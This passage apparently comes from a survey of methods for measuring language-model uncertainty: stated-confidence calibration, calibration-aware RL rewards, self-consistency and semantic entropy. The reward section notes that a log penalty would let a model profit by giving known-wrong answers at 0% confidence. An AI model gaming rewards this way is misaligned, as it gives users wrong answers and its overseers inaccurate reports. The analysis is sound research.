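The forecasts were far too high at every level. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every conjecture would have scored. But the AUROC was 0.714, so a solved conjecture usually had a higher forecast than an unsolved one. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the conjectures that had the highest forecasts, but to ignore the percentages themselves.

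This ranking rests on only nine successes. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so the forecasts had fewer than nine independent tests.

The way the problems were selected also exaggerates the overconfidence. Because the model included only conjectures that it rated at 50% or more, it was likely to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated. It may have overestimated the difficulty of problems it left out, but nobody tested those. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 62% and 10%, though. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. It rated one problem at 90% because it could reduce the problem to certain inequalities, which it then failed to prove.

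### When higher confidence means more errors

Some small models are more confident about plausible inventions than about real facts. Mason and Anand tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Their questions covered common facts, true facts that sound unlikely (wombat droppings are cube-shaped), obvious inventions, plausible inventions such as a syndrome with a made-up name, and things nobody could know. Confidence was moderate for real facts and highest for the plausible inventions.

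Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, depending on the model, so fabricated answers tended to have higher confidence than correct ones. The scores are still informative, because someone who knew about this pattern could reverse the ranking and get an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72. Token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.757 across the four models on a set of 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. But it failed on citations, where the models' invented references had lower entropy than real ones.

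Mason and Anand argue that you can't tell from text alone whether a model knows what it is talking about. Their example is a question about the conclusions of a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto. An honest model should report the conclusions if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A model with no information about whether the study exists must respond the same way in both cases. It can't give both the right answer and the refusal a probability above 50%, so in at least one case it will respond correctly at most half the time.

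The proof is sound, but it treats honesty as a choice between answering and declining. A model could also answer and give a low probability of being right. If the studies it is asked about exist half the time, and it states their conclusions correctly whenever they do, 50% would be a well-calibrated estimate. The argument shows that a model, like a person, can't be certain without the necessary information.

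### Why the results differ

How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends a good deal on the difficulty of the task. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan they had registered in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic questions from the US law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

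A model can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect when they find it in people. It appears when confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% on an easy test to 55% on a hard one, while its stated confidence falls from 90% to 80%. It is then 5 points underconfident on the easy test and 25 points overconfident on the hard one. Two researchers who each used a different one of these tests would reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is overconfident.

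Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty of a task without changing its subject by having models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also had to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables provide the actual chance, so the test doesn't depend on whether a single guess was right. For a margin of one year, the models reported a 34% chance on average, but the actual chance was just under 10%. The five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 on the whole test, compared with 0.15 for the other six.

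The same effect fits the results for GPT-5.6-sol, whose confidence stayed at 98% while its accuracy fell from the chart quiz to the documents. It also fits the results on the mathematical conjectures, which were by far the hardest of these tasks and had the largest gap between confidence and accuracy. But difficulty can't explain why models differ so much on the same questions. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be underconfident on all four types of question in Confidence Bench, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on two of them.

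How the model is asked also matters. Yax and colleagues asked for a prediction before the model had written anything, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for a confidence score along with the answer and explained the scale. Mei and colleagues tried four prompts on reasoning models, including one that asked for confidence at each step and one that asked for five candidate answers with probabilities. They concluded that the prompt makes much less difference to reasoning models than to earlier ones.

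### Does longer reasoning help?

A longer reasoning trace gives a model more chances to detect a mistake, but it also adds more text supporting an answer the model has already chosen. Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. They conclude in their abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but their detailed results are more mixed.

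Averaged over the two models and all the datasets, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. Little changed on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that the models already answered well. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly but the ECE rose much more, because the models became more confident in their wrong answers. This makes sense, since reasoning can help a model solve a physics problem but can't supply a date it never learned.

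Confidence Bench makes a controlled comparison of reasoning effort only for GPT-5. The model's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. ffrench-Constant and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning effort improves calibration. However, the score improved only from low to standard effort, and the difference between standard and high is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Accuracy changed little, from 75% to 77% and then 76%.

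The two experiments suggest that longer reasoning improves stated confidence where it also improves the answers. Both tested only a few models that are now old, so newer ones may behave differently.

Mei and colleagues also had models read the reasoning trace in a new session and estimate their confidence again. In one example, a model had dated an artwork to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. When told to look for flaws, it identified the date as a rough guess based on the artist's biography and lowered its confidence to 20%. On average, calibration improved when models were told to look for flaws and got slightly worse with a neutral prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became worse calibrated.

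These improvements may come from a general lowering of confidence rather than from the models finding real flaws. Lowering an overconfident model's reported confidence will reduce its calibration error, even if the confidence falls equally for right and wrong answers. The most critical prompt raised the error on StrategyQA, where the models were already mostly right, as one would expect if it lowered confidence in general.

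### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model gains nothing by reporting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that it depends on stated confidence as well:

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

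Here $o$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The second term is the Brier penalty. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

It might seem that a model could exploit this reward by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence and never paying a penalty. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

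$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

which is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average if the model reports 60%, while an answer that is certainly wrong earns at most 0. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its actual chance.

A logarithmic penalty for bad confidence does not have this property. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and report 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

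Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of these paragraphs, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. They then tested it on more HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
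| None (base model) | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model answered more HotpotQA questions correctly, but its stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With the new reward, accuracy was almost as high, and stated confidence did help distinguish them, on unfamiliar datasets too. The model was also less likely to give high confidence to contradictory answers when it attempted the same question repeatedly. However, its expected calibration error (ECE) on the unfamiliar datasets was still 0.21, so stated confidence typically differed from accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

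In the model trained only for right answers, the probabilities of the answer tokens ranked HotpotQA answers with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 of the specially trained confidence reports. But the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, because the model had usually reached an answer in its reasoning and then gave the answer tokens probabilities close to 1.

### Why the reward sometimes fails

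Later attempts with the same kind of reward were less successful. When Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the calibration error fell but the AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its usual confidence scores towards its average accuracy without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

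Wang and colleagues trace this to how reinforcement learning works. The model generates responses, and training strengthens those that receive above-average reward. If the model almost always reports 95%, it rarely reports 40%, so training has few chances to strengthen 40% even when that answer would receive more reward. In a simplified version of the problem, they show that the push towards or away from each number is proportional to the model's current probability of reporting it.

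Their remedy is to train the model on examples with a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's target confidence is halfway between its own score and the share of the 50 that were right. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. They then choose examples so that every target value appears equally often. With this training, both calibration and ranking improved under all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

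*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar problem with Qwen3-14B. In the longest run with this kind of reward, average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. These runs had little tuning, so they are weak evidence that the method fails. Training the same model on examples reduced its ECE to 0.031. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that trained models state only a few confidence values, and proposes calculating confidence from the probabilities of all the possible numbers instead of using the one the model writes.

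### What trained confidence tracks

Even when training works, it is unclear what the model has learned. Yax and colleagues trained their ten models to predict their own accuracy. They read the predictions from each model's internal activations with a probe, a small classifier trained for this purpose. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics not covered by the training questions.

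They then compared the predictions with a property they call output consistency. For a question with $M$ options, it is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. It is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when all options are equally likely. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its output consistency is 0.88, although it has only a 1% chance of answering correctly. A prediction that follows consistency will be far too high here.

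On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained prediction followed the consistency of its answers more closely than their accuracy. The prediction had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it was high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, while the medical test questions came from different specialties than the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic had to predict their accuracy in medicine or science, their predictions again followed consistency.

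Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learn how well they usually do on questions like those in training, much as an outside observer could, and that on other questions they rely on how concentrated their own probabilities are.

These models answered without reasoning, and a probe supplied the confidence, so the experiment doesn't directly test the method of Damani and colleagues. It suggests one reason why calibration training helps less on unfamiliar material, and why it may never catch errors that a model makes with complete consistency. For detecting confusion, confidence that follows consistency may be more useful than confidence that follows past success, because consistency indicates whether the model is undecided between answers, while past success on similar questions reveals little about whether it is confused by the present one.

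### Acting on a statement of confidence

Confidence matters most when it affects what a model does next, such as whether it answers alone or looks something up. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested whether a sentence about confidence has this effect. They gave reasoning models a question and a search tool, stopped them at the end of their reasoning trace, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let them continue.

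Nine open models, tested on two sets of questions, chose the tool more often after the sentence expressing doubt, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. The question and the preceding reasoning were identical in each pair of runs, so the sentence must have caused the change. In most experiments, the sentence had at least as much effect when it was written in the first person as when it was attributed to an expert.

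The models were poor at judging when to follow the inserted sentence. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a changed decision as appropriate if the model switched to using the tool on a question it got wrong unaided, or switched to answering without it on one it got right. A median of 42% of the changes were appropriate, only 2 percentage points more than if the same number of changes had been made on random questions. Without an inserted sentence, the models did have some sense of when they needed help, and used the tool more often on questions they would otherwise get wrong, by a median of 5.6 points.

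These results show that a statement of confidence can change what a model does, whether or not the statement is true. An accurate warning could lead a model to seek help when it needs it, while a false assurance could stop it from checking a wrong answer. But the experimenters wrote the statements themselves, so the results don't establish that a model's own statements of confidence are accurate or have the same effect.

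## What does disagreement between repeated answers show?

Comparing repeated answers to the same question only requires access to the model's output, so it works even when a developer hides the token probabilities. The answers should agree if the model has learned the relevant fact and differ if it hasn't. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. A model will almost always complete "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer", because its training text probably mentions Messi many times. Many professions could plausibly follow "John Smith is a", so repeated sampling will produce several of them.

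Repeated sampling can also reveal that a reasoning model has no settled answer, even if each trace makes its own answer look nearly certain.

### Self-consistency

Self-consistency began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models work through each problem 40 times and took the most common final answer. They reasoned that a problem often has several valid routes to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted only the first distance and answered 40 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school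 word problems, taking the most common answer raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The share of answers that matched the most common one was strongly correlated with accuracy, so Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed using low agreement as a sign of low confidence. When they gave more weight to solutions with a higher length-normalised probability, accuracy stayed about the same, at 74.1%. The model had given right and wrong solutions similar probabilities, so agreement was a better guide to correctness than these probabilities were.

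The most common answer can be right even when agreement is low. If a model reaches the right answer in 15 of 40 attempts and gives a different wrong answer in each of the other 25, the right answer is still the most common, with only 38% agreement.

### Comparing whole passages

A majority vote requires short answers that a program can match. Manakul and colleagues also compared repeated answers, but used longer texts. They had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. Human annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found only 27% accurate. GPT-3 then wrote 20 more versions of each passage at temperature 1, and the researchers tested five ways of comparing the original with the new versions.

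The best way to score a sentence was to ask ChatGPT whether each new version supported it. A "yes" counted as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score was the average. If 15 of the 20 versions did not support a claim about where someone was born, the score would be 0.75. Another variant needed much less computation and used the word in the sentence that appeared least often across all the versions.

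| Method | PR-AUC for finding inaccurate sentences | PR-AUC for finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Average token probability | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Least probable token | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Rarest word across the versions | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT's comparisons | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The method was less successful at finding serious errors in passages that GPT-3 had not made up entirely. Its PR-AUC on these was 0.53, compared with 0.30 for chance. When ChatGPT compared the same sentences with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score was 0.65. The two comparisons had done equally well across all the sentences. Disagreement was a good sign that GPT-3 knew little about a person, but a weaker guide to individual errors in a partly accurate passage.

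### Semantic entropy

Two answers can use different words and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, deal with this by grouping answers by meaning before they measure how widely the answers vary. ("Hallucination" is the common term for a fluent but false statement by a model.)

The method first samples ten answers to a question at temperature 1. It then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Entailment is judged in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together. A program uses GPT-3.5 to check for entailment between each new answer and the first member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

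Finally, they add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of group $c$ given the question $x$. If the model's developer hides the token probabilities, $P(c \mid x)$ can be estimated as the share of answers in group $c$. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy and found that it works about as well.

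Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean Canberra but each uses a different wording, they form one group and the entropy is 0. A program that counted every wording as a separate answer would get ln 10 = 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers, although the model had not disagreed with itself at all.

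Semantic entropy also includes the less common answers, which self-consistency leaves out. In the example, if the four answers other than Canberra each named a different city, self-consistency would still be 60%, but semantic entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.23.

Longer texts are harder to compare, because one biography of a person may describe their family and another their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy over these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

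### How well disagreement predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, using five sets of questions on general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Its average AUROC for predicting wrong answers was 0.790, while entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored only 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687.

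Semantic entropy is meant to detect what its developers call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. They state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. As *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out, semantic entropy is zero when every sampled answer is the same wrong one. Chen and colleagues object more generally that most uncertainty measures capture how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct.

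The test covered all wrong answers, including those the model repeated consistently. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. That is plausible, but a separate score for confabulations would require a way to identify them that doesn't rely on disagreement.

More recently, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, gave 130 tasks to four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and sampled five answers per task from each model at temperature 0.7. They computed the entropy of the final answers, which they call answer instability. Its AUROC for detecting mistakes was between 0.75 and 0.80 for three of the models. For GPT-4o it was 0.64, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.51 to 0.77) because there were few mistakes to detect.

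The AUROC also varied by type of task: it was 0.68 on word problems, 0.66 on multiple-choice questions, and 0.96 on instructions such as writing a sentence about the weather without using any digits. The last figure is misleading because, for these instructions, the program recorded only whether each response had followed the rule, so it was comparing the results of correctness checks. Someone who can run such a check doesn't need to estimate whether the response is right.

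Arana and colleagues conclude that grouping answers by meaning brings no measurable benefit on structured tasks, but their experiment can't show whether it would help. Their version of semantic entropy standardised the format of the answers and then grouped exact matches, which makes it almost the same measure as answer instability.

Sampling several answers is not always worth the extra computation. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B could solve. They scored the predictions with macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to solvable and unsolvable problems. Self-consistency over five answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75, while the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76. Thoria and colleagues had found that agreement between answers had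 a much larger advantage on science questions, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and on which token score it is compared with.

Semantic entropy can even be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, found this tendency when testing four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 600 responses in all. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.638 in the same test. The semantic entropy result may partly reflect differences between the three subject areas, because Cherif pooled them even though the most error-prone had 37 times the error rate of the least.

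### Changing the question

Repeating the same prompt reveals only the disagreement that comes from random sampling. It can miss contradictions between different versions of a question, because a model may answer each version consistently but give conflicting answers across them.

If a model tends to choose option B regardless of its content, its answers will be consistent as long as the options stay in the same order. Shuffling the options would reveal the bias toward that position. Negating the question provides another check. A model that answers "yes" both to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and to "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" has contradicted itself, even if it gives the same two answers every time. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1, so 0.9 and 0.6 can't both be right. But this contradiction may come from misreading the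 word "false" rather than from uncertainty about the capital.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, study how a language model's answers change when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. They borrow the term "semantic illusion" from research on people, who often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. They define it in language models as a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly under some equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting. If the model never gets the question right and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation.

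Farquhar and colleagues defined the word differently, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Their earlier paper uses "confabulation" for an answer that changes arbitrarily, while the later one uses it for an error that no rewording corrects. If a model gave a different wrong answer every time, its answers would fit both definitions.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, with up to 30 paraphrases of each. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and 2% were cases where the model expressed uncertainty. When they told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, the share of confabulations fell to 4% and the share with expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. A question counted as expressed uncertainty if the model expressed it in even one version, so the models may still have answered most versions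 without expressing doubt.

Kim and colleagues take a semantic illusion as evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge but applies it inconsistently. They checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely on average, which suggests that the new wordings did not give hints. However, one correctly answered paraphrase is enough to count as an illusion, and for the typical illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each attempt has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in 10 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Some of the illusions were therefore probably lucky guesses.

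The distinction helped predict which errors could be corrected. Kim and colleagues applied seven existing methods that use uncertainty to detect or correct errors, giving them only the original wording. Among the errors they detected, the methods corrected about 30% of the illusions but only 4% of the confabulations. This fits the idea that the correct answer to a question that produces an illusion is stored in the model, but a model that is sometimes right by chance may also be right by chance when a method makes it try again. In either case, an answer that changes with the wording is evidence that the model has no stable answer.

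### Questions with several right answers

All these methods assume that a question has one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, show mathematically why this matters. They compare two questions about diabetes. A well-informed model should always answer "insulin" when asked which hormone someone with type 1 diabetes lacks, but it could reasonably vary its answer when asked to name a medication for type 2, because several are suitable.

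They define a model's epistemic uncertainty as the gap between its distribution over answers, $p$, and the true distribution, $p^*$:

$$\text{EU} = \sum_{y} p^*(y) \log \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

If only one answer $y^*$ is right, the epistemic uncertainty reduces to $-\log p(y^*)$, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. Disagreement between repeated answers can then set a minimum for it. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four answers, the right one has at most 25%, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\log 0.25 \approx 1.39$. Agreement gives a weaker guarantee, because the model could give a wrong answer a high probability. Tomov and colleagues prove that this is unlikely only if the model performs well on average and is often confident.

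Neither result holds when several answers are right. One of their questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, which consists of heat, fuel and oxygen. They estimate a true distribution of 35%, 36% and 29% from how often the relevant facts appear together in text. A model that matched this distribution exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty under their definition, but its semantic entropy would be 1.1, higher than the 0.90 of the model that did not consistently answer Canberra. They prove that no formula based only on a model's distribution over answers can reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty. On two sets of questions with several valid answers, they find that existing measures do little better than chance.

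Their definition is stricter than most users would need. It would assign high epistemic uncertainty to a model that always answers "oxygen", even though that answer is always right. The near-random results therefore concern how well the measures estimate the gap between two distributions, and don't establish that disagreement is equally useless for predicting wrong answers.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, did test how well uncertainty measures predict wrong answers, and found a smaller loss on ambiguous questions. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a system rejects answers at random and 1 if it rejects all the wrong ones first. For Qwen3-14B, semantic entropy scored 0.64 on TriviaQA, where most questions have one answer, and 0.42 on AmbigQA, where more than half the questions are ambiguous.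 AmbigQA is also harder, so ambiguity may not explain the whole difference. But when they sorted questions by predicted ambiguity, the error rate rose clearly with semantic entropy only where ambiguity was low.

One of their examples is the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Both 256, the total number, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing, are acceptable answers. A predictor that used only semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong. Adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity lowered that chance to almost zero.

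Adding these estimates for all questions raised the score for semantic entropy to between 0.51 and 0.76, depending on the dataset. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose their settings using the same questions they report results on. Ambiguity was hard to detect. The estimate was 0.53 for the Pac-Man question and 0.44 for how many lines a sonnet has, a question with only one right answer.

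### When ambiguity causes no disagreement

When a model answers an ambiguous question repeatedly, it often doesn't switch between interpretations. In Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy distinguished the ambiguous AmbigQA questions from the others with an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than chance. A likely reason is that models usually answer as if one interpretation were the obvious one and rarely ask for clarification, as Goloburda and colleagues observed when they removed essential context from questions. If a model picks the same interpretation every time, its answers will agree even though it can't know what the user meant.

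*MAQA* (2024) also found that the AUROC of uncertainty measures fell much further when a question had several right answers than when it was ambiguous.

In tests by Goloburda and colleagues, the best measure also depended on the type of question. On questions with several right answers, some scores based on token probabilities did better than those based on agreement. On questions with missing context, asking the model to state its confidence worked well, especially with larger models. But on a mixture of all the question types, agreement alone was often the best signal, so disagreement is still useful in general despite its known weakness on one type of question.

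### Temperature, sample size and grouping

The amount of disagreement also depends on the temperature. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.50, but at temperature 0.7 it is 0.37. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and Arana and colleagues used 0.7, so a threshold that works in the first study may be wrong in the second.

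A small sample can hide disagreement altogether. At temperature 1, the same model would give five identical answers about 33% of the time, and ten identical answers about 11% of the time. Five answers also allow only seven entropy values, from complete agreement to five different answers. Arana and colleagues argue that this is enough because the most useful distinction is between complete agreement and any disagreement. However, a single unusual answer can turn complete agreement into disagreement.

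Even with a large sample, semantic entropy is accurate only if the answers are grouped correctly. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where the grouping failed. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The full date entails the year but not the other way round, so the program put the answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. The opposite mistake, grouping answers that differ in meaning, would make an uncertain model look certain. No fixed rule can avoid both mistakes, because whether a difference matters depends on the question. In this case, the day matters only to someone who needs the exact date.

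## Why do models repeat the same wrong answer?

Comparing a model's repeated answers cannot reveal a mistake that it makes every time. How much this matters depends on how many of its mistakes are like this.

### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that a model repeats. They take the answer that a model gives with greedy decoding and sample 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer is wrong and all 16 answers have the same meaning, the error is self-consistent.

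A model can make a self-consistent error, repeating the same wrong answer across samples, even when it gives another answer substantial probability. Suppose that at temperature 1 it gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 80% and another one-token answer 20%. At temperature 0.5, it would repeat the wrong answer 15 times in a row about 40% of the time. At temperature 1, it would do so less than 4% of the time, so sampling at the higher temperature might have revealed the other answer.

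Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science exam questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

Tan and colleagues tested how well existing signals distinguish self-consistent errors from right answers, then repeated the test with an equal number of other errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on the others. This failure follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, because the test selected them for their lack of disagreement. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary. It would be exactly 0.46 if every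 self-consistent error had zero entropy and 8% of the right answers had more than zero.

Signals unrelated to disagreement, including token probabilities, also did worse, which is more informative. The score for a probe of the model's internal activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

As a remedy, Tan and colleagues ran the question and answer through a second model, trained another probe on its activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. In the same test, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Much of the improvement may come from the second model being more capable. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best weighting gave the second probe 85% when the second model was Llama-3.1-70B and 100% when it was Qwen2.5-72B.

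### How often high agreement accompanies a wrong answer

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each participant drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number.

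Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement among a model's answers and whether the most common answer was right. The correlation was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, but only between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1's agreement was at least 0.8 in 77% of its results on GPQA, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its error rate on all the GPQA questions was 52%, so accepting only answers with high agreement would hardly have lowered it.

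The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed with each other less often and were right slightly more often. When it was told to reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong, compared with 39% without this instruction.

Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. Ding put the options of 48 GPQA questions into two random new orders and drew 50 answers for each. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) also found that a preference for certain letters was the strongest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from differences in overall skill. However, that pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

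Ding's participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which versions of the models they used. Ding later repeated part of the comparison with known versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, at the same accuracy, but the sample was too small to confirm that agreement is a worse guide to correctness in the larger model. A few GPQA questions may also have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would make a repeated right answer look like a consistent error. The main experiment did not include reasoning models.

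Consistent errors also limit the benefit of majority voting. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote over many answers is almost always wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared single answers with votes over 64 answers on GPQA Diamond. Voting made a right answer less likely on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama. Most questions were so hard for these small models that their most common answer was wrong, but the total gain from voting on the other questions was larger than the loss on these.

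### Consistent errors in newer models

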